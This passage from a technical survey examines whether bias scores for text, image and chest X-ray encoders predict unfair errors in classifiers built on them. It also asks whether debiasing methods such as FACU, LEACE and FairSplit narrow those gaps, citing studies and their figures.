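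A probe is a small classifier that predicts a protected attribute, such as race or gender, from an encoder's representation. For a chest X-ray encoder, it might predict the patient's recorded sex from the image's vector. The probe's accuracy or AUC is the encoder's score. Probes can also measure stereotypes. In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) trained a probe on a language model's vectors for openly gendered words, such as "she" and "man", then applied it to words such as "nurse" and "engineer". They compared its accuracy at sorting the second set by stereotype with its accuracy on 100 random groupings of that set.

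Different bias scores often give conflicting results for the same encoder. Tokpo and colleagues scored edited versions of BERT with a variant of WEAT and with a score based on the probability of "he" or "she" in a blank, much like the one Steed and colleagues used. One edit sharply reduced the first score and raised the second, while another did the reverse. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) scored 13 language models with two versions of WEAT and the same 60 job titles. The published scores from the two versions correlate at −0.13, so at least one version must be a poor measure of the models' gender bias.

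### A first test in two languages

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether WEAT predicts harm in working systems. They point out that researchers first used WEAT to show that word vectors reproduce the associations psychologists find in people, and only later to predict the behaviour of systems built on those vectors.

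The team trained word vectors with word2vec and fastText, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. They then froze the vectors and trained systems on top of them. One system did coreference resolution in English, working out whom a pronoun refers to. Others detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. The team measured each system's bias as the difference between groups in recall (the TPR) or in precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct). For coreference, they compared sentences that fit job stereotypes with sentences that defy them.

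The team used two methods to make the vectors more or less biased. One removed stereotypical or anti-stereotypical sentences, up to 5% of the pre-training text. The other moved pairs of words such as "she" and "housekeeper" closer together or further apart in the finished vectors. The team scored every altered version with WEAT and trained a new system on it.

| Task and type of bias | Correlation between WEAT and the system's bias |
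|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | Moderately positive with word2vec, none with fastText |
| English hate speech, gender | None overall |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | Never positive, moderately negative for precision with fastText |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | None overall, with positive and negative exceptions |

The lack of correlation for English hate speech hides two opposite patterns in recall. Recall gaps rose with WEAT when the team adjusted the vectors after training, but fell as WEAT rose when the team changed the pre-training text. Lowering WEAT by the same amount could therefore narrow recall gaps with the first method and widen them with the second.

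The encoder clearly affected the gaps in precision, even though WEAT did not predict them. With unaltered fastText vectors, precision was 10 percentage points higher for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women. With unaltered word2vec vectors, it was 4 points lower, so changing the encoder reversed the direction of the gap.

The Spanish experiments also showed how easily word lists can give misleading results. In the existing Spanish translation of WEAT, the nouns for science and for the arts were almost all grammatically feminine, and words of the same grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors. The team had to rebalance the lists, often by replacing nouns with adjectives that have both masculine and feminine forms.

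### Matching the score to the task

A low correlation may mean only that the two scores measure different biases. One of the English word lists tests whether the vectors associate men with mathematics and women with the arts, while the coreference test is about jobs such as physician and secretary. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) repeated the English experiments with word lists taken from each task's data. They created 45 versions of the vectors for each comparison and measured rank correlations.

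| Task and type of bias | Standard WEAT lists | Lists taken from the task |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

For coreference, WEAT went from useless to highly predictive. But Katô and Miyao changed the vectors as well as the measurement, using expanded versions of the task's word lists, so the two columns describe different sets of vectors. The high correlations show that moving "secretary" towards "she" in a frozen encoder makes the system more likely to link the two words. This is good evidence of bias transfer, but weaker evidence that WEAT could rank encoders not altered in this way. Even the vectors with a WEAT score of zero left a gap of about 0.1 in the F1 score, the combined measure of precision and recall.

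Matching the words did not help with hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest that the tasks differ in how closely they resemble what the score measures. Coreference links one job to one pronoun, much as WEAT does, but a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech. They also point out that precision and recall can move in opposite directions. If the vectors associate African-American English with hateful words, a detector will flag more tweets in that dialect, both hateful and harmless. Recall then rises while precision falls, so the F1 score may hardly change. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the separate correlations for precision and recall were small too.

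Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, had already tried a similar alignment on 19 language models. They fine-tuned the models to detect toxic comments and hate speech, and measured how much false positive rates varied between groups. Correlations with a metric related to WEAT were mostly weak. When they replaced the metric's general pleasant and unpleasant words with non-toxic and toxic ones, all six correlations with these two classifiers rose. The correlation for race and hate speech rose from −0.05 to 0.49, the highest of the six, while the one for gender and toxic comments rose only from −0.12 to 0.04.

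Cabello and colleagues point out another possible mismatch. An association score is about the people a text mentions, but a fairness test may be about the people who write it. In their thought experiment, southerners use "northern" as a negative word and northerners never use it. Making the vector for "northern" neutral would not change a sentiment classifier's accuracy on northerners' texts, but would reduce its accuracy on southerners' texts.

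They also compared three association scores for their 13 language models with two measures of how well each model's guesses for a missing word matched those of men and women. They conclude that the scores are uncorrelated with these measures, but they trained no classifiers. Their published figures give correlations between −0.15 and 0.19 for five of the six pairs, and 0.61 for the sixth. Roughly one in seven sets of six correlations would include at least one that large by chance alone, so the exception may be a coincidence.

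### Strong correlations in image retrieval, weak ones after training

The strongest correlations come from encoders used without further training. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* covers two sizes of CLIP and a version of BLIP-2. In one experiment, the researchers took 1,000 face images for each of six groups, such as Black women and white men. They gave each face a WEAT-style score by comparing it with 25 very positive and 25 very negative words. They then used the encoder to retrieve the 500 closest matches from about 20,000 words, and averaged how positive people find those words.

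Across 114 such analyses, the mean correlation between the two measures was 0.83. Of these, 42 were baselines, which tested, for example, whether pleasant images retrieve pleasant words. In the four experiments on bias itself, the mean correlations were between 0.78 and 0.91.

These experiments trained no classifier, and both measures come from the same similarities between images and words. A face whose vector lies near positive words has a high score and also retrieves positive words, so a strong correlation is expected. The paper argues that the relationship is not trivial, because its strength varied between groups. For instance, when BLIP-2 retrieved images from group labels, the correlation was 0.86 for white women and 0.51 for Asian men. But each correlation compares images or texts within one encoder, so it does not test whether more biased encoders retrieve more biased results.

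Ramos and colleagues compared encoders and found that bias in an encoder did not consistently carry over to the systems trained with it. They trained systems with ten of their 29 versions of CLIP, chosen for their similar accuracy so that differences in general ability would not obscure differences in bias. None of their 28 correlations was statistically significant. The strongest, between ethnicity bias in CLIP and skin-tone bias after training, was 0.61 (p = 0.06).

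The encoder scores are themselves open to doubt, partly because they depended on which images were used. Ramos and colleagues grouped the test images by their positions in the encoders' vector spaces, which produced recognisable themes. They then ranked all 29 encoders by gender bias, once on the whole dataset and once on each theme.

| Photographs | Correlation with gender bias on the whole dataset |
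|---|---|
| Watermarked | 0.59 |
| Music | 0.29 |
| Walking | 0.16 |
| Sports | −0.01 |
| Guitars | −0.12 |

A developer who wants to classify sports photographs would learn almost nothing from the overall ranking. Some of the low figures may be noise, since a theme could contain as few as 100 images. Either way, a single bias score for a whole encoder does not reliably predict bias on a narrower task.

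The contrast between trained and untrained uses also appears in work on language models. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) summarises earlier studies as finding that a model's bias scores correlate weakly with its bias on tasks after fine-tuning, and more strongly when developers adapt it through prompts. This is consistent with the view that task training can displace or override an encoder's associations, and also with the simpler explanation that an encoder's score is closer to the outcome when developers change the model less after scoring it.

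### Chest X-rays: weaker encoding, wider gaps

Medical images allow a direct comparison between a probe and a trained classifier. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) froze Rad-DINO, an encoder for chest X-rays, and trained classifiers to recognise eight labels, such as pneumonia and a collapsed lung. They trained on about 332,000 MIMIC-CXR images and measured how much the AUC for each race, sex and camera view differed from the overall AUC. They resampled the test set to balance the groups without changing how common each disease was.

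One kind of classifier combined information from four encoder layers before its final linear heads. The team trained it with four different sets of layers, then trained probes to predict race from the representations it had learned.

| Layers used | Race probes (AUC) | Pneumonia (AUC) | Gaps between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early: 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.864–0.880 | 0.839 | Among the widest |
| Late: 9, 10, 11, 12 | 0.950–0.954 | 0.852 | Narrower |
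| Split: 2, 3, 11, 12 | 0.939–0.945 | 0.842 | Narrower |
| Even: 3, 6, 9, 12 | 0.943–0.946 | 0.855 | Among the widest |

Gupta and colleagues found the largest gaps with the early layers, even though these encoded race most weakly. The evenly spaced layers encoded race strongly and also had some of the widest gaps, so weaker encoding did not consistently go with wider gaps. Low accuracy may explain part of the pattern, because the early layers gave the lowest AUC for six of the eight labels, and features that are poor for diagnosis may fail some groups more than others. The study tested only four choices of layers, in one encoder and on one dataset.

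The same study compared three classifiers built on the frozen encoder: a linear head on the final layer's vector, a small neural network that transformed that vector first, and a method that combined several layers. Race was harder to predict from the transformed vector (AUC 0.77 to 0.83) than from the original (0.88 to 0.89), but the two classifiers had similar patterns of disparity. The method that combined layers encoded race most strongly and gave the best diagnoses. Its gaps were wider for some combinations of disease and group and narrower for others.

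Askari and Golnari (2026) provide another comparison in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, using the CheXpert dataset. They measured how often a classifier wrongly labels patients as having no finding. The gaps below are for small neural networks trained on two frozen encoders, BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO.

| Attribute | Probe AUC, BiomedCLIP | Probe AUC, RAD-DINO | Gap, BiomedCLIP | Gap, RAD-DINO |
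|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.89 | 1.00 | Near zero | Near zero |
| Race (gap: Black and white patients) | 0.68 | 0.78 | 9.5 points | 10.6 points |
| Age (gap: under 40 and the largest age group) | 0.78 | 0.90 | 16.7 points | 13.6 points |

Sex was the easiest attribute to predict from either encoder, but there was almost no gap in diagnosis between the sexes. RAD-DINO encoded age more strongly than BiomedCLIP but had a narrower age gap. Two encoders are too few to establish a trend, but the result for sex shows that an encoder can represent an attribute almost perfectly without a matching gap in diagnosis.

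### Encoded information that the head does not use

Training fits a probe's weights to separate the groups, but fits a classification head's weights to predict the task labels from the same vectors. A linear head uses the gender information in a vector only to the extent that its weights align with the direction that separates men from women.

A hypothetical example with two encoders shows how this can reverse a ranking. It includes only real surgeons and assumes that, within each gender, their vectors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The head's weights have length 1, and its threshold is midway between the two groups' average scores.

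| | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between men's and women's average vectors | 4 | 1 |
| Accuracy of the best gender probe | 98% | 69% |
| Cosine between the head's weights and the gender direction | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Difference between average scores | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| TPR gap | 16 points | 31 points |

The difference between average scores is the distance multiplied by the cosine. Encoder A carries far more gender information, but its head uses little of it. An encoder's bias score can capture the first row of the table but not the third, because the third depends on the head's weights, which do not exist until the head is trained on a task.

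The cosine depends on both the encoder and how much gender helps to predict the task labels. Strong encoding of gender therefore makes it easier for a head to rely on gender, but does not determine whether it will.

A probe may also miss the cause of a performance gap between groups. It measures how well the encoder's vectors separate the groups, but a classifier needs vectors that separate sick patients from healthy ones within each group. If an encoder captures the signs of pneumonia poorly in X-rays of older patients, a classifier could miss many of their cases even without using age directly, and a more accurate age probe would not reveal why.

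### Why a null result from a few encoders is weak evidence

Even a perfect score would often fail to produce a significant correlation in studies of this size. With ten encoders, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study would miss it about seven times in ten. The 28 correlations in the CLIP study do not solve this problem, because they all use the same ten trained models. The strongest of them is also not good evidence of transfer, since at least one of 28 correlations is likely to be fairly large by chance.

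Poor measurement weakens correlations further. A standard formula gives the expected result when the errors in the two scores are independent:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second).

Reliability here is the correlation between repeated measurements of the same quantity. If the true correlation is 0.8 and both scores have a reliability of 0.5, researchers can expect to observe a correlation of only 0.4. The disagreement between versions of WEAT and the changes in CLIP's ranking across photographs suggest that reliability is often low. The classifier's bias is also noisy because it varies with the random seed and the test sample.

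Askari and Golnari asked the related question of whether patients whose demographics an encoder represents strongly are also easier to identify as part of a classifier's training data. A non-significant result would not show that the two are unrelated, so they used equivalence tests, which are more demanding. These require the whole 95% confidence interval for the correlation to lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and all 72 tests on CheXpert met that condition. The intervals could be this narrow because each test compared thousands of patients.

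No study of classifier bias comes close to that precision across encoders. Even with an observed correlation of exactly zero, a study using an ordinary correlation would need about 385 independent encoders to meet the same standard, and 44 to rule out correlations beyond 0.3 in either direction. Askari and Golnari also found that their three encoders had the same ranking for demographic encoding and for privacy risk, but they draw no firm conclusion from this match, which would occur by chance one time in six.

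Researchers can get more data points by comparing occupations or images within one encoder, as Steed and colleagues did, but a shared cause in the pre-training text and the task data could produce any correlation they find. Altering one encoder many times, as Katô and Miyao did, gives more data and better control, though the result may apply only to that kind of alteration.

### What an encoder score can still be used for

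Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still consider WEAT useful for describing bias in human texts, where the associations themselves are the subject. It can also show that an encoder has a bias and help researchers choose which groups to include in a later test. If an application uses the encoder's similarities directly, as image retrieval does, a score based on those similarities predicts the results much better than it predicts the errors of a trained classifier.

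A probe can sometimes help to limit the possible harm, because it estimates the total variation distance between the groups' vectors, which caps the TPR gap. Among people with the same true label, if a probe identifies the group correctly for a share *q* of a sample with equal numbers from two groups, the distance is at least 2*q* − 1. If the best possible probe is right 55% of the time, the distance is 0.10, and no head can have a TPR gap above 10 points. An accuracy of 98% sets almost no limit on the gap. A developer cannot rule out that a stronger probe would do better, so a low score is reassuring only after several kinds of probe have scored low.

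Cao and colleagues recommend choosing between encoders with a score as close as possible to the intended application. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* recommends combining several scores, preferably including some that do not use the vectors directly, and testing the finished classifier as well. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues argue that finding a word list, encoder and task for which the score is predictive may take as much work as testing the application. Testing the application often takes little work when the encoder is frozen, since the developer only has to train a linear head on each candidate and compare the error rates. Most of the work is usually in getting a test set with labels for both the task and the groups.

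## Does removing bias from an encoder make its classifiers fairer?

Researchers can also test for bias transfer by reducing the bias in an encoder, retraining the same kind of classifier on it, and checking whether the gaps between groups narrow. This test doesn't rely on a bias score to predict the outcome. Steed and colleagues tried it with RoBERTa and found almost no effect. Other teams have found effects ranging from barely measurable to large.

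### Debiasing during one fine-tuning, testing after another

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) reported an early positive result in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one dataset with a method that reduces bias, then replaced the head and fine-tuned the whole model on other data without debiasing.

For hate speech, the method penalised the model whenever removing an identity term such as "Muslim" changed its prediction. The team used posts from the social network Gab and from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. They tested the final classifiers on 77,000 template sentences and added up how far the false positive rate for each identity term was from the overall rate, so a lower score means less bias.

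| How the team trained the classifier | Gab, after other Gab posts | Gab, after Stormfront | Stormfront, after Gab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the task only | 21.5 | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Earlier fine-tuning, no debiasing | 17.7 | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Earlier fine-tuning with debiasing | 10.0 | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Debiased on the task itself | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

The debiased encoder always gave a less biased classifier than ordinary fine-tuning did, but much of the improvement came from the additional training. In the transfer from Stormfront to Gab, earlier fine-tuning without debiasing lowered the bias score by 6.0, and debiasing lowered it by another 1.8. From Gab to Stormfront, the reductions were 3.3 and 1.4. Over six runs, debiasing's own contribution was about 1.3 standard errors in both directions, so it could be chance. Debiasing's effect was much larger and clearer when both stages used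 Gab posts.

The effect is weaker for occupational biographies, even within one dataset. The average TPR gap between men and women was 13.8 points with ordinary fine-tuning. It was 12.6 points when the encoder had first been fine-tuned without debiasing, and 12.0 when it had first been fine-tuned with debiasing. Debiasing on the task itself reduced the gap to 9.6 points.

Transferring a debiased encoder sometimes worked better than debiasing on the task itself. Classifiers of toxic tweets were tested on 20,000 presumably harmless tweets in African-American English. Ordinary fine-tuning left 78.8% of them unflagged, debiasing on the task itself left at most 77.5%, and using an encoder debiased on other tweets left 81.2%. Transfer from biographies to coreference resolution failed. Fine-tuning the encoder on biographies first raised the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences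 from 8.0 to 10.5, and debiasing reduced it only to 9.3. Attempts to correct several biases in one encoder were also unreliable, and one combination produced unusable coreference systems in five of six runs.

Jin and colleagues tracked how much predictions changed when they removed an identity term, to explain why a correction can survive further training. This sensitivity was low in the debiased encoder. Its gradient was also low, so small changes to the weights barely affected it. Both stayed low throughout the second fine-tuning. Freezing the debiased encoder, which should preserve the correction even better, gave mixed results. It lowered the bias score from 12.2 to 7.8 on Gab but raised it from 6.9 to 8.2 on Stormfront, and it made the classifier less accurate in both cases. The team suggests that the head may rely on simple, misleading cues when the encoder is frozen.

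### Balancing a language model's stereotypes

*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* tests a more targeted change, called fairness-aware concept unlearning (FACU). The researchers asked language models questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" and measured the probabilities of the answers "women" and "men". They rescaled the two probabilities to add up to 1 and called the absolute difference between them the stereotype gap. Llama-3.1 gave the stereotypical answer an average probability of 0.780 and the other answer 0.220, a gap of 0.560.

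FACU retrains the whole model to minimise

−λ₁*L*(stereotypical answer) + λ₂*L*(other answer) + λ₃(difference between the two probabilities)² + λ₄(drift from the original model).

*L* is the usual training loss, which is low when an answer is likely, and the λs are weights. The first two terms make the stereotypical answer less likely and the other answer more likely. The third keeps the model from overcorrecting, and the fourth preserves its behaviour on neutral prompts. Without the third term, Gemma-2's probability for the stereotypical answer fell from 0.807 to 0.000, which replaced one extreme bias with the opposite one.

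The team then used the models on three tabular datasets, predicting whether people in Utah had a job (ACS Employment), whether a person earned over $50,000 (Adult), and whether a person was a good credit risk (German Credit). They turned each row into text. In one setup, they froze the language model and trained a logistic regression on its vectors. In the other, they fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the original weights. The table shows the demographic parity gap before and after FACU. This gap is the difference between the shares of men and women who receive a positive prediction.

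| Model | Stereotype gap | ACS Employment | Adult | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, frozen | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.084 → 0.071 | 0.302 → 0.299 | 0.079 → 0.073 |
| Gemma-2, frozen | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.071 → 0.054 | 0.303 → 0.301 | 0.063 → 0.067 |
| Phi-3, frozen | 0.418 → 0.029 | 0.075 → 0.063 | 0.303 → 0.302 | 0.038 → 0.024 |
| Llama-3.1, fine-tuned | as above | 0.051 → 0.045 | 0.308 → 0.303 | 0.050 → 0.118 |
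| Gemma-2, fine-tuned | as above | 0.047 → 0.039 | 0.313 → 0.303 | 0.107 → 0.078 |
| Phi-3, fine-tuned | as above | 0.075 → 0.073 | 0.342 → 0.331 | 0.138 → 0.070 |

Most of the changes are improvements, but they are much smaller than the change in the encoder. Llama's stereotype gap fell by 89%, while the parity gap of the classifier built on its frozen vectors fell by 15% on ACS Employment and 1% on Adult. The team also measured the gap in accuracy between men and women and the sum of the TPR and FPR gaps. Across all three measures, 24 of 27 comparisons improved with frozen models and 23 of 27 with fine-tuned ones.

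Six of the seven exceptions were on German Credit. With Gemma's frozen vectors, all three measures got worse there, and the sum of the TPR and FPR gaps rose from 0.094 to 0.141. With Llama fine-tuned, that sum rose from 0.130 to 0.240 and the parity gap more than doubled. These results may be mostly noise, because the dataset has only 1,000 people. If a test set contained 100 men and 100 women and the classifier approved 70% of them, the parity gap would have a standard error of about 0.065. The fine-tuned models were also right only 64% to 68% of the time, while approving everyone would be right 70% of the time, so changes in their gaps, in either direction, don't mean much.

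The statistical evidence is weaker than one would expect from the number of comparisons. The team averaged results over three splits of each dataset but didn't report how much they varied. Their p-value of 0.019 for the parity gap matches a one-sided sign test in which eight of the nine pairings of a fine-tuned model and a dataset improved. Such a test ignores the size of the improvements and treats the nine pairings as independent, although they share three models and three datasets. The p-value for the accuracy gap was 0.089.

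For each split, the team also kept the version of the classifier that was most accurate on the test data, and measured fairness on the same data. This somewhat inflates the accuracies. It doesn't necessarily favour either encoder, because the team applied the same rule to both, but it adds noise to differences that are often only a few thousandths.

The effects may be small partly because FACU corrected something narrower than the model's gender bias. On BBQ and CrowS-Pairs, two sets of questions about stereotypes outside finance, Llama's gap fell by 38% and 31%. Phi's fell by only 10% and 5%, even though it had fallen by 93% on the kind of question used for retraining. The researchers say they have not established a direct or monotonic relationship between encoder bias and fairness in the classifier.

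### Did the language models amplify the bias to begin with?

The team also trained a logistic regression on the original columns, without a language model. On ACS Employment, its parity gap was 0.215, compared with 0.084 for the classifier built on Llama's original vectors. In these data, 51% of men and 41% of women had jobs, a gap of 0.10. If both classifiers predicted employment more often for men, the one trained on the columns more than doubled this gap, while the one built on Llama, a strongly stereotyped model, slightly reduced it.

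Before debiasing, the encoders narrowed the parity gap but widened the gap in accuracy between men and women, from 0.117 with the raw columns to 0.132 with Llama's vectors and 0.199 with Gemma's. Debiasing with FACU reduced the accuracy gap to 0.097 for Llama and 0.104 for Gemma. A developer who measured only one of these gaps before debiasing would conclude that the encoders had made the classifier either fairer or less fair, depending on which gap they chose.

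On Adult, the classifiers amplified the bias in the labels. *FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) reports a difference of 0.198 between men's and women's true rates in that dataset. With Llama's frozen vectors, the parity gap exceeded this difference by about 0.104 before FACU and 0.101 after it. With the raw columns, the excess was 0.128. Removing most of the stereotype from the encoder therefore left the amplification almost unchanged, which suggests that the amplification came mainly from the task data or the way the classifier learned.

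### Changing the encoder and the task data together

In a small experiment in the same study, the team tested debiasing the encoder and augmenting the task data, separately and together. They augmented the data by adding a copy of each training example with the person's gender reversed, which weakens the link between gender and label. These are the parity gaps for logistic regressions on frozen vectors.

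| Model and task | Neither change | Encoder debiased | Task data augmented | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ACS Employment | 0.084 | 0.071 | 0.080 | 0.014 |
| Gemma, ACS Employment | 0.071 | 0.054 | 0.061 | 0.014 |
| Phi, ACS Employment | 0.075 | 0.063 | 0.073 | 0.016 |
| Llama, Adult | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.291 | 0.288 |
| Gemma, Adult | 0.303 | 0.301 | 0.298 | 0.301 |
| Phi, Adult | 0.303 | 0.302 | 0.291 | 0.289 |

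On ACS Employment, making both changes reduced the gap by far more than the sum of their separate effects. For Llama, debiasing the encoder alone reduced the gap by 0.013 and augmenting the data alone reduced it by 0.004, but doing both reduced it by 0.070. This may be because bias in either the encoder or the data was enough to sustain most of the gap, as Steed and colleagues found with toxic comments.

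The pattern appeared with all three models, so it is less likely to be due to chance, although all three used the same data. It did not appear on Adult, or on ACS Employment when the team fine-tuned the models.

### Erasing group information from the vectors

FACU balances a model's associations, but gender can still be recovered from its vectors. Concept erasure tries to remove the group information itself. *FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives the basic argument for erasure. If the vectors are statistically independent of group, any classifier that uses only the vectors must give every group the same distribution of predictions. The paper adds that exact independence generally can't be achieved in practice.

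A widely used method, *LEACE* (2023), aims for a weaker property that it can achieve exactly, which is that all groups have the same average vector. For two groups, it replaces each vector *z* with

*z* − Σ^½ *P* Σ^−½ (*z* − μ),

where μ is the average vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the vectors vary together. Reading from the right, the formula centres the vector, rescales it so that the data vary equally in every direction, uses *P* to pick out the part along the line between the two groups' averages, undoes the rescaling and subtracts the result. Among all linear edits that equalise the averages, this one changes the vectors least. If each input's group is known, a simpler version shifts each group's vectors by a constant until the averages meet.

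If the two groups have equal averages, μ₁ − μ₀ is zero, so a linear head gives both groups the same mean score whatever its weights. On the data used to fit the eraser, no linear classifier can predict the group better than a constant guess. The guarantee does not extend to new data or to nonlinear classifiers.

It also does not cover people with the same true label, who are the ones a TPR gap compares. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that the two goals conflict. Let π₁ and π₀ be the shares of positive cases in the two groups, and *m*₊ and *m*₋ the average vectors of positive and negative cases. If the groups had equal averages within each label, then

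μ₁ − μ₀ = (π₁ − π₀)(*m*₊ − *m*₋).

LEACE makes the left side zero. If π₁ and π₀ differ, *m*₊ and *m*₋ must then be equal, so a linear head can no longer learn the task. If a linear classifier still works after erasure, its inputs must therefore differ between groups within at least one label.

Suppose 60% of the men and 20% of the women in a sample are surgeons, and a head scores surgeons 1 point higher than other people of the same gender. This alone raises men's average score by 0.6 points and women's by 0.2. The averages must be equal after LEACE, so women must score 0.4 points higher than men in the same occupation. If the original head gave men and women in the same occupation the same scores, erasure would create a TPR gap in women's favour. If it scored men higher, erasure might narrow the gap or reverse it.

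He and colleagues applied LEACE to four image encoders and 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA. Group information within each label remained in all four encoders. A variant that equalises the averages within each label avoids the conflict, but it needs the task labels, so it must be refitted for each task.

Simai and Ravfogel (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, note that nonlinear methods erase more but have lacked formal guarantees and often reduce accuracy. The reduction can be severe if the task data are skewed. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports an experiment that erased race from vectors used for sentiment analysis until race was predictable only 55% of the time. With balanced data, the typical TPR gap fell from 0.136 to 0.091 and accuracy from 75.4% to 74.5%. With an 80% imbalance, the gap fell from 0.382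 to 0.092, but accuracy fell from 72.4% to 57.8%, so the classifier became fairer partly because it was close to guessing.

### Erasure on chest X-rays

Askari and Golnari ran the clearest medical test. They used LEACE to erase sex, race and age together from frozen CheXpert vectors, trained small neural networks on the resulting vectors, and measured how often these classifiers wrongly labelled patients as having no finding. The table shows each group's rate minus the comparison group's rate, in percentage points, averaged over three runs. For age, the comparison group is patients aged 60 to 80.

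| Group | BiomedCLIP, before → after | RAD-DINO, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 16.7 → 5.4 | 13.6 → 10.1 |
| 40 to 60 | 8.6 → 3.5 | 6.9 → 5.1 |
| Black patients, compared with white | 9.5 → 4.4 | 10.6 → 9.6 |

For patients under 40, the reduction was 11.3 points with BiomedCLIP (95% interval 7.3 to 15.3) and 3.5 points with RAD-DINO (2.7 to 4.2). The interval for the racial gap with BiomedCLIP included zero. AUC fell by about 0.02 for BiomedCLIP and 0.01 for RAD-DINO. These effects are much larger than those FACU had on its classifiers, although intervals based on three runs are rough.

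For patients over 80, the BiomedCLIP gap changed sign, from −2.7 points to +3.5. The algebra would predict this change if older patients are less often free of findings. A classifier that can detect age will then tend to classify young patients as healthy and old ones as ill. Equalising the average scores corrects the error for the young and can overcorrect it for the very old. The study does not test this explanation, and the algebra applies only loosely because the study's classifiers were nonlinear.

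The erasure was far from complete. The next table shows how well probes could predict each attribute after LEACE, as an AUC.

| Attribute | BiomedCLIP, linear probe | BiomedCLIP, nonlinear probe | RAD-DINO, linear probe | RAD-DINO, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.442 | 0.561 | 0.511 | 0.692 |
| Race | 0.512 | 0.591 | 0.541 | 0.666 |
| Sex | 0.564 | 0.794 | 0.683 | 0.994 |

A nonlinear probe could still identify sex from RAD-DINO almost perfectly. RAD-DINO also retained more information about age than BiomedCLIP did. The classifiers were nonlinear too, so they may have used this information, which could explain why the age gaps shrank less for RAD-DINO. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only two encoders.

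Askari and Golnari fitted the eraser on all patients, including those in the test set, because they were studying the effect of erasure, not proposing a method for hospitals. A hospital would have to fit it on past patients and might see a smaller benefit. They also did not compare it with removing the same number of unrelated directions, so some of the change could come from disturbing the vectors in general, although the small loss in AUC makes that less likely.

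Even a clean result would not show where the bias came from. Erasing age removes any association that the encoder learned in pre-training, but it also stops the head from learning one from the X-ray labels, so the age gap would shrink in either case. The experiment shows that these classifiers relied on age information in the vectors and that a developer can reduce the harm by removing it, but not that the encoder had linked youth with health before the head was trained. FACU tests such inherited associations more directly, because it changes them without hiding gender, and its effects were small.

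### Does a debiased space help with a second task?

Developers would like to debias an encoder once for every later use. Shkabrii and colleagues tested a modest version of this with three frozen image encoders. They trained a small network on top of each encoder that produces 256 numbers and learns which of them to pass to the head. Their method, FairSplit, penalises any statistical dependence between those numbers and gender, and pushes gender information into the numbers the head never receives.

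They trained this network to recognise high cheekbones in CelebA images, using gender labels. They then froze its weights and, without using gender labels, trained a new linear head to predict whether the person is young. They compared the result with the same network trained without the fairness penalties.

| Frozen encoder | Parity gap on the second task | TPR gap plus FPR gap | Average precision |
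|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 21.4 → 9.1 | 23.6 → 4.8 | 96.5 → 93.1 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 23.4 → 12.2 | 29.4 → 8.5 | 96.6 → 93.6 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 23.5 → 9.1 | 35.3 → 7.1 | 95.2 → 90.9 |

Average precision summarises how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones. The gaps are in percentage points, and the differences are many times larger than the variation over five runs. The second head could have learned the link between youth and gender in CelebA from its own labels, but it largely did not, presumably because gender was no longer easy to extract from the encoder's features.

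In Orgad and colleagues' work on biographies, by contrast, a new head brought back most of the bias that balancing had removed. FairSplit changes the vectors that every later head receives.

However, both tasks use the same kind of celebrity photograph and the same protected attribute, so the result provides little evidence about a medical encoder or an unforeseen group. The result also depends on a linear head. After FairSplit was applied to CLIP vectors for four CelebA tasks, a linear probe identified gender only 50% to 64% of the time, but a nonlinear probe did so 89% to 97% of the time. In a separate experiment on networks trained end to end, FairSplit cut the parity gap from 52.8 to 18.3 points with a linear head and from 53.7 to 23.1 points with a nonlinear one.

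The loss in accuracy depended on the task data. When Shkabrii and colleagues varied only the gap between how often men and women smiled, the loss in average precision grew from 0.9 points at a 5-point gap to 6.7 points at a 45-point gap. An encoder's developer cannot know this loss in advance, because it depends on tasks that others will choose later.

### Why earlier debiasing failed

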